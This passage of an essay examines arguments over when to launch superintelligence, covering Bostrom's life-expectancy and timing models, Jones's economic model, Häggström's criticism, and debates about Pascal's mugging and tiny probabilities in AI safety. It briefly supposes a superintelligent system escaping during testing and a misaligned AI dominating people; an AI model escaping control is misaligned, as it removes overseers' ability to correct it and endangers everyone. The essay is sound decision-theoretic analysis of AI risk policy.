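In his analysis, Bostrom counts only the interests of existing people, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He also leaves out considerations that most educated people would find outlandish, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation.

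### How a 97% risk can be worth taking

In the first model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

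If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

If people care only about the average number of years they can expect to live, the launch is the better bet for any x below about 97%. A 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, slightly more than 40 certain years.

The threshold depends on how many years people gain and how much better their lives become. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to one-third, since a two-thirds chance of 60 years averages out to 40. If it also made life twice as good, the threshold would rise to two-thirds.

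Bostrom does not call a 97% risk acceptable. In an online discussion of the paper, he told a reader that the first model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that it ignores many important factors. He adds several of them in later models.

### How long to wait

People could delay superintelligence while researchers make it safer, just as a heart patient might postpone surgery if a better surgeon will be available next year. In Bostrom's second model, each year of delay cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage, but the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year.

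Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. At a risk of 40%, another year removes four percentage points, which is worth a 2.5% chance of dying first. At a risk of 10%, it removes only one point, and people should already have launched. In symbols, let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and r the rate at which the risk declines. People should launch once the risk has fallen to

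(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

When the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19%. People who start with a risk of 50% should wait a little over nine years.

Both very slow and very fast progress in reducing the risk shorten the wait. If an initial risk of 50% fell by only 1% a year, waiting would achieve so little that people should launch at once. If it fell by 90% a year, waiting less than two years would be enough. The longest waits come when the initial risk is very high and progress is fairly slow.

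Bostrom then makes three changes. He discounts future years, so a year of life counts for less the later it comes. He assumes life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now. He also lets each extra year add less value than the one before, since few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. The table adds these changes one at a time, with figures calculated from the formulas in his appendices.

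| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking if the choice is now or never | Best wait if a 50% risk falls by 10% a year | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life also becomes twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Extra years also have diminishing value | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

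Discounting greatly changes the first column. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year today. The 1,400 years are then worth only about 33 present years, compared with 18 for an ordinary remaining life. The 97% figure therefore depends on giving full weight to distant centuries.

The best waiting time changes much less, because people still mainly need to live until the launch and then survive it. A more attractive future cannot justify launching immediately however high the risk. Even if life afterwards were infinitely good, people facing a 50% risk that fell by 10% a year should wait about three and a half years (with the same discount rate and no diminishing value), because waiting would improve their chance of reaching that life.

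The risks at launch are still enormous compared with the limit of one in 10 million that Price and Connelly suggested.

The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but the actual rate is about 0.8%, because most people alive today are young or middle-aged. If the rate stayed at 0.8%, people in the first row of the table should wait until the risk fell to about 6% instead of 19%, which would take 20 years. The rate will rise as these people age, so the best wait would be somewhat shorter than 20 years, but still well above nine.

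### Fast to the capability, then a short pause

The timing of the delay also matters. Bostrom distinguishes the years before anyone can build superintelligence from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. In the earlier period, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research.

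He expects this to produce rapid progress at first, then diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems. In his scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year in the first weeks or months of the pause, 25% a year for about another year, then 5% or 10%, and eventually 2%. Three months at the fastest rate would reduce a 20% risk to about 15%. Over those three months, the average person would have a 0.6% chance of dying, even at the model's high death rate. Years later, with the risk at 10% and falling by 2% a year, twelve months of work would reduce it by only 0.2 percentage points.

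The best pause in these scenarios often lasts months or a few years. Speeding up the period before the pause can also be worthwhile, to reach the productive phase sooner. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, where a system would normally be ready in five years, the best launch date for some starting levels of risk is 1.3 years away.

These results depend largely on the assumed burst of safety progress. If researchers learned little more from the finished system than from its predecessors, there would be less reason to hurry towards it. The pause might also come too late if a superintelligent system could escape during testing, because in the model the danger starts at deployment.

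If tests can reveal something about the danger, the best policy is to launch early when a system keeps passing and wait longer when it keeps failing, rather than pause for a fixed time. Bostrom models this with a decision-maker who initially thinks the risk equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. The system is tested each time safety work reduces the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk, for example, has a 30% chance of failing each test. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, and they help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

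### People who cannot wait

Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more reason to want an early launch, because they have less to lose if it fails and many of them will not live to see a safer one. A healthy teenager is much more likely than a person of 85 to survive a ten-year delay.

Some philosophers, known as prioritarians, think that helping a badly off person matters more than giving an equal benefit to someone better off. If policy followed this principle, the interests of the old, the sick and the poor would count for more, and the best launch date would usually be earlier.

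But whether an 80-year-old is badly off in the relevant sense is debatable. She has few years left, though she has already had many more than a child. Bostrom considers the view that about 70 years make a full life and that living much longer adds little. On that view, the young would have the stronger claim, because a failed launch could deprive them of years that the old have already enjoyed. It would then be best to wait significantly longer before launching.

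He rejects this view because he thinks people confuse long life with the illness and loneliness that now accompany old age. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but weaker evidence that they would risk everyone's death to get more of it.

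### More money or more years

Longer life is crucial to the argument. Charles Jones compared the danger of extinction with the benefits of faster economic growth before he asked how much to spend on reducing the risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he assumes that AI raises living standards by 10% a year but that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. He chose the growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and he describes the risk figures as made up for illustration.

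He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gained, so people should start using the AI. As they get richer, they become willing to pay more for a year of life, and they should stop using it once a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year.

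How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the previous one, and at 3, a quarter as much.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
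|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, people keep gaining a great deal from each doubling of their income, so a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth taking. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, money can improve life only up to a limit. If a year of an average American's life is worth 6 units now, infinite wealth would raise that only to 7. Nobody with these preferences should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death, even for immediate infinite wealth.

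The results are also sensitive to the yearly risk. At 2% a year, the danger is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption from the start, which is more than the AI adds, so people should stop at once under all three coefficients.

In a second model, Jones asks what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. The answer is again about a third with logarithmic utility, but 2% or less with a coefficient of 2 or 3. If AI also halves the death rate, even people with a coefficient of 3 should accept a risk of about 25%, because a rich person gains little from buying more but still values more years of life. Jones describes longer life and existential risk as being "in the same units", since a person who avoids dying of cancer gains years of life that a catastrophe would take away.

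With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% and a 3% discount rate, halving the death rate would justify a similar risk, about 23%. A superintelligence that greatly reduced deaths might therefore justify a lot of risk, while one that only made people in rich countries richer would justify little. Jones points out that poor people could reasonably accept more risk to become richer, because they would gain more from each extra dollar.

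Jones's simple model leaves out the possibility that waiting would make AI safer. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends the analysis to include pauses. After a correction to its code, a pause became the best choice for some parameter values.

### If humanity's future counts

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström forcefully criticizes Bostrom's paper. He credits Bostrom with a major influence on his views about AI. His main objection is to Bostrom's decision to count only people now alive, because he cares about future generations.

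The restriction makes a large difference. Suppose the risk that launching leaves humanity with no future starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. In Bostrom's basic timing model, people should launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32% and the average person can expect another 774 years of life. If people were willing to give up a tenth of those years for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years and halve the risk to 16%.

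The model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, as Bostrom notes in a footnote. A reader replied that hardly anyone would kill 97% of humanity to give the rest 1,400 years, yet that outcome leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom answered that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected numbers are the same. That distinction is reasonable, but it concerns how the deaths come about and does not explain why the end of humanity would be no worse than the deaths of the people then alive.

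Bostrom has told other critics that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can learn from studying one part at a time. He also notes that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. But giving future people less weight is different from giving them none. In his 2003 paper on delayed technology, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if they reduced existential risk.

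Bostrom similarly warns in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because nobody can simply set the date of superintelligence and because a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a kind of deniability clause. He writes that if critics attack the conclusions as reckless, Bostrom can answer that they are only the results of a calculation, not his recommendations. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he leaves for later, and he dreads the paper reaching policymakers. This is a fair complaint about emphasis, since the surgery comparison is much more memorable than the list of exclusions, but it doesn't show that the calculations are wrong for someone who accepts their assumptions.

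### What people want besides more years

Even people now alive may want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, the continuation of humanity, or a world they still understand. Häggström suspects that if you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, most would find the question absurd and reject even a 1% risk.

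Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers, so he expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. This reply covers only existing relatives and friends and leaves out any wish for humanity to continue, which he told another critic belongs in a separate analysis.

Bostrom also allows for only modest risk aversion. The curve he uses comes from studies of how people value length of life. A person with those preferences would refuse to stake her life on a coin flip if winning doubled her remaining years, but would accept if winning multiplied them by 2.6. Many people would probably refuse that too. Häggström offers no survey to support his guess about public opinion, but Bostrom's results can describe what is good for people by their own standards only if they reflect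 people's actual attitudes to such gambles.

A defender of the calculation could say that people are confused about their interests and would choose the gamble if they thought clearly. Häggström considers this paternalism, which he finds particularly dangerous when the supposed benefit comes with a 95% chance of killing everyone. In Bostrom's basic model, launching at once is best at that level of risk only if further work would not make the system safer.

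### Who would live longer

Bostrom assumes in his models that everyone who survives the launch gets the longer life. He acknowledges that citizens of the leading country, or the people who build the system, might gain more than others, but treats this as outside the scope of his paper. If only one survivor in ten lived another 1,400 years and the rest lived another 40, the average would be 176 years, and the highest risk worth taking in the first model would fall from 97% to 77%. If only one in a hundred benefited, the highest risk worth taking would be 25%.

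These averages conceal a conflict. For the people who gain nothing, any risk of extinction is a pure loss.

The calculation is the same if everyone would benefit but superintelligence has only a one-in-ten chance of being able to extend life that much. With future years discounted at 3%, that chance would justify a risk of only about 7%. Someone who doubts that aging is curable, or that companies would make the cure widely available, can therefore accept Bostrom's method and reach a far more cautious conclusion.

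He also counts only extinction as a disaster. He notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, so the acceptable chance of misalignment could be even higher than the acceptable chance of extinction. Several readers drew the opposite conclusion, because people might survive under permanent domination or in conditions worse than death, whereas the heart patient risks nothing worse than dying in surgery.

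Finally, superintelligence may not be the only way to live longer. Narrower AI tools or ordinary medical research might slow aging, and some readers complained that Bostrom does not estimate how likely this is. He does say that if people became confident that deaths from aging would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence. It would be much safer by then, and most people now alive could expect to still be alive. He thinks progress against aging has been slow so far, but agrees that faster progress would be a good reason to wait.

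## Is the argument a case of Pascal's mugging?

People on both sides of this debate multiply a probability by something very large, such as the deaths of everyone alive, the lives of all future generations or centuries of extra life. Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a man hands his wallet to a stranger because of a promise he almost certainly shouldn't believe.

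### From the wager to the mugging

In the *Pensées* (1670), the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God probably does not exist. If God rewards believers with eternal happiness, the possible gain is infinite, and an infinite gain multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. A religious life requires only finite sacrifices, so belief is the better bet. The philosopher Derek Leben lists the main objections in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*. People can't force themselves to believe something because they would benefit from it, and believing for personal gain seems wrong. It is also unclear what an infinite gain would be, and some other god might punish everyone who chose the wrong religion.

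Eliezer Yudkowsky described a version of Pascal's wager without infinities in a 2007 blog post, and Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay him many times over. When Pascal refuses, the mugger claims to have magical powers that can grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has these powers and would keep whatever promise he made. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Dividing that by 10 quadrillion gives an expected gain of 100 days in exchange for one, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

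Doubting the mugger more would not have protected the victim. If he gives the promise a probability p and his wallet is worth c, any promise larger than c / p makes the offer a good one, and the mugger can promise as much as he likes. Someone who reasons this way must also treat a 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10⁴⁰ units of value as equal to 10²⁰ units for certain, because 10⁻²⁰ × 10⁴⁰ = 10²⁰. The online essay *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* uses these figures to illustrate an equivalence that people find hard to accept. A person who had taken this gamble once a second since the Big Bang would still have less than a 1% chance of winning even once.

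Baumann (2009) pointed out that the mugger in the dialogue names the prize only after Pascal has committed himself to a probability. Pascal could instead say that the more the mugger promises, the less he believes him. Hiller and Hasan (2023) continue the dialogue this way in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*. Their Pascal puts the chance of receiving x days at 1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), so his expected gain is always less than a millionth of a day. The mugger then introduces a boss who will have 2ˣ colleagues silently make the same promise, and the expected gain again grows without limit. Pascal can reply with probabilities that fall even faster, but his only reason for choosing them would be to keep his wallet.

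### Why it is hard to ignore tiny probabilities

Fanaticism is the view that a large enough payoff, however improbable, outweighs any certain good. It follows from the rule of expected value if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) gives an example from Bostrom's 2003 work on space settlement. By Bostrom's most conservative estimate, lowering existential risk by one part in a trillion trillion would be better than saving 100,000 lives. Someone who chose to lower the risk by that amount would let 100,000 people die and almost certainly achieve nothing.

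Most people would like to reject fanaticism, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that rejecting it has unwelcome consequences. They imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. You accept, and he keeps offering new exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1% of its current value. After 50,000 exchanges, your ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die that night.

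If each exchange is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive (A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C), the last ticket must be better than the first. Anyone who accepts that is a fanatic (Beckstead and Thomas say "reckless"). Someone who gives up transitivity may prefer every ticket to the one before it and still prefer the first to the last, so she could keep trading in a circle. The remaining option is to refuse an exchange, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. On this view, at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.

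Timidity seems less sensible when applied to smaller risks. Suppose a raffle gives you a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid person might refuse to exchange it for a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. But suppose you could change the prize so that, if you win, you have a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving 999. This is plainly better. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes, you have a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise save nobody. Each change was an improvement, but together they amount to the exchange that the timid person refused.

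Hayden Wilkinson's 2022 paper *In Defense of Fanaticism* makes another argument for fanaticism, which Russell reconstructs. Someone who rejects fanaticism will sometimes rank a risky option no higher than a safe one, but rank it higher once she accounts for her uncertainty about how many good lives there were in the ancient Indus Valley. Neither option can affect that number. If she found out exactly what happened there, she would go back to thinking the risky option no better, whatever she learned. She therefore knows what she would conclude after years of archaeology but still has to judge differently today, which Wilkinson finds more absurd than fanaticism.

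Russell shows that fanatics have the same problem. In the St. Petersburg game, someone flips a coin until it comes up heads, and the prize is two happy lives if that happens on the first flip, four on the second, eight on the third and so on. The expected prize is infinite, so a fanatic who uses expected value prefers the game to any prize it could actually produce. If she is offered two separate games, the second with slightly better prizes, she should choose the second. But if she then learned its result, whatever it was, she would wish she had chosen the first game, whose result is still unknown.

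Beckstead and Thomas also argue that a timid person has to let events in distant galaxies affect her decisions. If there is a limit to how good the universe can be, and events elsewhere have already brought it close to that limit, then rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty would hardly matter. But it is also hard to maintain that distant lives never affect which gamble is better. Russell gives an example with three gambles. W is the St. Petersburg game, and X and Y have the same chances as W but one life fewer in every prize, so each is worse than W. A separate coin flip links their results to W's. On tails, X produces one life less than twice W's result and Y produces one life; on heads, X and Y swap. If distant lives never affected which gamble is better, two copies of W in different galaxies would have to be better than X in one and Y in the other, even though both pairs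 always produce the same total number of lives.

Russell says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and that all the consistent views are very strange. So a critic can't refute the case for reducing AI risk just by showing that it relies on fanatical reasoning, because rejecting fanaticism has strange results too. But a defender who uses that reasoning is relying on a principle whose implications philosophers still find hard to accept.

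### Ways to refuse the mugger

The simplest solution is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended it. If the cut-off is one in a quadrillion, Pascal can ignore the one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his promise.

It is hard to decide what a rule for ignoring small probabilities should count as one outcome. Beckstead and Thomas ask what happens if the devil offers you a 50% chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any reasonable cut-off, so someone who ignored every one of them would ignore the whole offer. They repair the rule by ignoring only the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties, but they think the repaired rule is still too timid.

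People can also divide a series of choices so finely that the risk of each one seems too small to count. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* roughly estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. With a cut-off of one in 100,000, nobody would need to look. But someone who crossed one road this way every day for 70 years would have nearly a one in five chance of being badly hurt. A cut-off would have to apply to the whole habit, which again raises Vredenburgh's question about AI systems of how long a series of choices people should judge at once.

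Another solution is to put an upper limit on value. If no outcome could be worth more to Pascal than a trillion happy days, a one in 10 quadrillion chance of any outcome would be worth at most a ten-thousandth of a day, and he could keep his wallet whatever the mugger promised. Some versions of Charles Jones's economic model have such a limit. With a risk aversion of 2 or more, even infinite wealth can improve a person's life only by a limited amount. A limit is plausible for money and perhaps for extra years of one person's life, but much less plausible for the number of people someone helps, since the billionth person rescued from a fire needs help as much as the first. Beckstead and Thomas find it especially hard to believe that additional years of suffering eventually stop making things much worse.

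Hiller and Hasan keep ordinary expected utility, with no cut-off and no limit. They point out that Pascal compares the mugger's promise with nothing, when he should compare it with everything that might happen if he refuses. Perhaps another stranger with magical powers will reward him for refusing. He has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger's story, so the two possibilities cancel out and he is left with the value of his wallet. Asking for the wallet is also evidence against the mugger's story, because someone with such powers would be unlikely to need 10 livres. Their solution resembles the old objection to Pascal's wager that there are many possible gods.

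It works only where the possibilities are symmetrical. Hiller and Hasan do not think a driver can ignore the tiny harm his car does to the climate, because driving is more likely to make the climate worse than better.

Leben makes a similar argument about AI. AI might destroy humanity, but humanity might also die out because it lacked AI to save it. He argues that if both possibilities are plausible and both losses are infinite, they cancel out, and people should build AI for its ordinary benefits. The cancellation depends on treating the losses as infinite, which makes a 2% chance and a 1% chance equally bad. If each loss is instead a finite 10,000, the expected losses are 200 and 100, and the difference could easily outweigh the benefits. To use Hiller and Hasan's answer against AI precautions, someone would have to argue that the evidence for the two dangers is about equally strong.

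Another response is to ask where the probability came from. In the discussion under *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a reader proposed that even a one-in-a-trillion chance should be taken at face value if it comes from good astronomical data, but that a made-up number could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives a reason to distrust made-up numbers, called the optimizer's curse. When people compare many possible actions, they often overestimate the value of the one that looks best, and the error tends to be larger when the estimates are more speculative. This is a good reason to reduce speculative estimates, but it doesn't determine by how much, and if the stakes have no limit, a large enough promise can overcome any fixed reduction.

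### Unlimited losses without a mugger

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar result without any strange promises. He argued that scientists have too little data to rule out extreme warming, so the probability falls only slowly as the outcomes get worse, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. If the harm grows faster than the probability falls, the expected loss has no limit.

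An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose there is a 1% chance that people's consumption falls to half its current level, a 0.5% chance that it falls to a quarter, a 0.25% chance that it falls to an eighth, and so on. With a risk aversion of 2, each halving adds twice as much harm as the one before, so the first three losses are 1, 3 and 7 units. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives 0.01, 0.015 and 0.0175. These contributions never shrink, so the total is infinite, and people should give up almost everything to remove the danger. If the probability fell by three-quarters at each step instead of by half, the total would be only about 0.027. People have observed too few disasters to tell which pattern is correct.

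The main criticism, made by the economist William Nordhaus and others, is that the result depends on assuming that the harm from extreme poverty grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. On that assumption, people should also give up nearly everything to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing all their consumption. But people accept small risks of death for modest sums, which suggests that they consider death a very large but finite loss. Weitzman recognized the problem and discussed limiting the loss with something like the value of a statistical life, but then the answer depends heavily on the limit chosen.

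For AI, this criticism largely removes the problem if only present people count. Jones gives each death a finite value, as do Shulman and Thornley, and a catastrophe can't kill more people than are alive, so the possible loss is limited. That limit doesn't hold for someone who counts an indefinite number of future people, or who thinks that permanent suffering under a hostile AI could be arbitrarily worse than death.

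### A mugging based on real research

Some people who compare AI safety to Pascal's mugging have fraud in mind. *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety* observes that if everyone paid such muggers, con artists claiming to be aliens would end up with all of the planet's resources. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the philosopher Dylan Balfour makes a comparison that is harder to dismiss, because his mugger relies on published research about existential risk.

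The mugger meets a descendant of Pascal in a pub and shows him estimates that about 10 quadrillion people could live on Earth before it becomes uninhabitable. He then claims that a secret organization is preparing a deadly plague, and that the brewery whose beer Pascal is drinking also runs the only laboratory close to a vaccine. The laboratory is £2 short on its electricity bill, so Pascal could save humanity by buying the mugger a pint. Pascal thinks there is a one in a billion chance that the plague is real and, if it is, a one in a million chance that the rest of the story is true. The chance that the whole story is true is therefore one in a quadrillion, which, multiplied by 10 quadrillion lives, gives an expected ten lives saved.

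Pascal objects that there is a 99% chance humanity will die out later from some other cause. That reduces the value of the pint to a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days if a life lasts 20,000 days. The mugger says 200 days, apparently a slip, and Pascal buys the pint.

The mugger then tells Pascal that he will face the same problem for the rest of his life. If he drives to a shop near an embassy, he might collide with a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents an equally absurd story about another shop, whose bright orange packaging might put a future leader in a bad temper, and hopes the two risks cancel out. The mugger replies that the risks are unlikely to be exactly equal, and with so many lives at stake, even a tiny difference should decide which shop Pascal chooses. Hiller and Hasan admit that their solution defeats this argument only where the risks really are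 symmetrical, and they think at least some are.

Balfour's example shows that once someone accepts the estimate of 10 quadrillion lives and multiplies it by a probability of success, almost any story about saving humanity becomes worth acting on. Good research on AI then has to compete with the brewery. The example does not show that existential-risk research is wrong, and the estimate itself may be perfectly reasonable.

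### The chance of making a difference

Defenders of AI safety often reply that the risk is too high for the comparison to apply. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in the field, when asked how likely human extinction was in the next decade, gave answers such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and none said one in a sextillion. Its own guess is perhaps 1%, which is about the share of Americans in prison and the kind of probability people deal with all the time.

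Elliott Thornley (2026), Shulman's co-author on the cost-benefit case, argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that this reply does not settle the matter, because the relevant probability is the chance that your action prevents the catastrophe. He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you would still be foolish to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't influence the coin.

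Suppose there is a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that if one is coming, a particular person's career in AI safety has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it. The chance that her work saves humanity is then one in 10 million. With about 8 billion people alive today, that is an average of 800 lives saved, without counting any future people. If her career costs $4 million in salary and equipment, each life costs $5,000 to save, compared with the $10 million or so that American agencies are willing to spend to save one.

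The table shows what happens if her influence is smaller. The last column uses Balfour's figure of 10 quadrillion future lives.

| Chance that she prevents a catastrophe that is coming | Chance that her work saves humanity, at a 10% risk | Present lives saved on average | Future lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 800 | 1 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | 1 million |
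| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.0008 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a quadrillion | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 0.0000008 | 1 |

In the second row, saving a present life costs $5 million, which is still within the range that governments accept. In the third, it costs $5 billion, and only the benefit to future people could justify her career. The overall risk makes much less difference than her influence. Raising the risk from 10% to 100% multiplies every figure by ten, but her influence might be a million times larger or smaller than she thinks.

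The figures also leave out any chance that her work does harm. If it had a 9 in 100 million chance of causing a catastrophe that would not have happened otherwise, the benefit in the first row would fall from 800 lives to 80.

Thornley believes that an individual's chance is high enough in practice, because the future of AI is still unsettled and his readers are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is a reason to reject odds like one in a quadrillion, but it is weak evidence for odds as good as one in a million, because a great many people are only a few introductions away from a president and hardly any of them change what a president does.

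Readers of the post also pointed out that many debates about AI concern what society should do. A government that faces a 10% risk can probably do something about it, and Thornley agreed that this assumption is safe enough to leave unstated. Another reader noted that small contributions can add up. If 10,000 people each lowered the risk by one in 10 million, without overlap, they would together lower it by 0.1 percentage points, the same reduction that Shulman and Thornley expect from their whole list of measures. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* similarly denies that an individual's low odds of preventing extinction by AI could mean that nobody should work on preventing it.

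Adding people helps only if their combined effect is large enough to matter. If ten thousand people each had one chance in 10 quadrillion, together they would have one chance in a trillion, and on average they would save less than a hundredth of one life among people alive today.

### Elections, engines and asteroids

People often act on small probabilities without feeling tricked. Robert Wiblin, in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, estimates that a volunteer on an American presidential campaign has between a 1 in 10 million and a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing who wins. People may think that campaigning is a waste of time, but nobody rejects it on principle for combining a low probability with high stakes.

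Wiblin guesses that a talented person who devoted a lifetime to preventing a global catastrophe would have a chance of success one or two orders of magnitude lower, or between one in a million and one in a billion. At those odds, she would save between 8,000 and 8 present lives on average. He also uses the comparison to argue against probability cut-offs. A cut-off might require one person to reject a project that a group of 100 should accept, because the group's chance of success is about 100 times higher.

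The first estimate has better evidence behind it than the second. Wiblin can base it on past vote totals and the number of campaigners, but nobody has a record of averted extinctions to use for the second.

*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* makes a similar comparison with safety engineering. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on well under one flight in a million. Pilots still train for engine failure, and airliners can fly on one engine. Most people admire a careful pilot, even though no single training session is likely to prevent a crash. The essay therefore suggests that nobody should dismiss a probability of one in a million or more as Pascalian, though it allows that a probability like 10⁻⁶⁰ might need different rules.

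Aviation differs from AI because there are millions of flights a year, so a one-in-a-million danger would cause several crashes and people can see the benefits of training. Extinction can happen only once, which makes asteroid defense a closer comparison. The essay puts the chance of a planet-killing impact at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century, and people are generally glad that astronomers watch for one. However, the asteroid probabilities come from a record of past impacts, and the search is cheap. The comparison supports paying for AI safety research much better than it supports spending 8% of GDP.

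### Who acts, and for whom

The accusation of Pascal's mugging is weakest against governments that act to protect people now alive. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by one in 65,000, which is a better chance than Wiblin's campaign volunteer has of making a difference. Critics may doubt that the money would achieve this much, but that is an ordinary disagreement about evidence. The mugger succeeds because he can always promise more, whereas the benefit of protecting people now alive is limited by how many of them there are.

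Whether an individual who wants to help people alive today is making a reasonable bet depends on how much influence she has. A researcher at a leading AI company could be in the first row of the table, and someone who shares a post about AI could easily be in the last.

The charge of Pascal's mugging is strongest against arguments that depend on astronomical numbers of future people. *Epistemics (Part 10)* discusses what it calls the "nontrivial probability gambit" and quotes defenders of this reasoning. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell writes that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. Another defender cites Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² happy people. A 1% chance is not Pascalian, but it is only the chance that the future could be that large. Multiplying the two figures gives 10⁵⁰ expected lives, so an act with one chance in 10⁴⁰ of saving them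 would be worth 10 billion lives. If a person's conclusion would hold even if her chance of making a difference were a trillion times smaller, it depends almost entirely on the size of the future, and evidence about AI hardly affects it.

Counting future people is not a mistake in itself. Someone who thinks a treaty has a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing extinction can care about 10 quadrillion future lives without basing her decision on a tiny probability. She could accept the cut-off, the limit on value or the many-muggers solution and still support the treaty.

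Making decisions without probabilities does not protect people from muggers either. If a stranger threatens to destroy humanity unless Pascal pays him, and paying would remove the threat, maximin requires Pascal to pay, however little he believes the stranger. Maximin avoids this result only if it is restricted to realistic threats, as in Gardiner's version.

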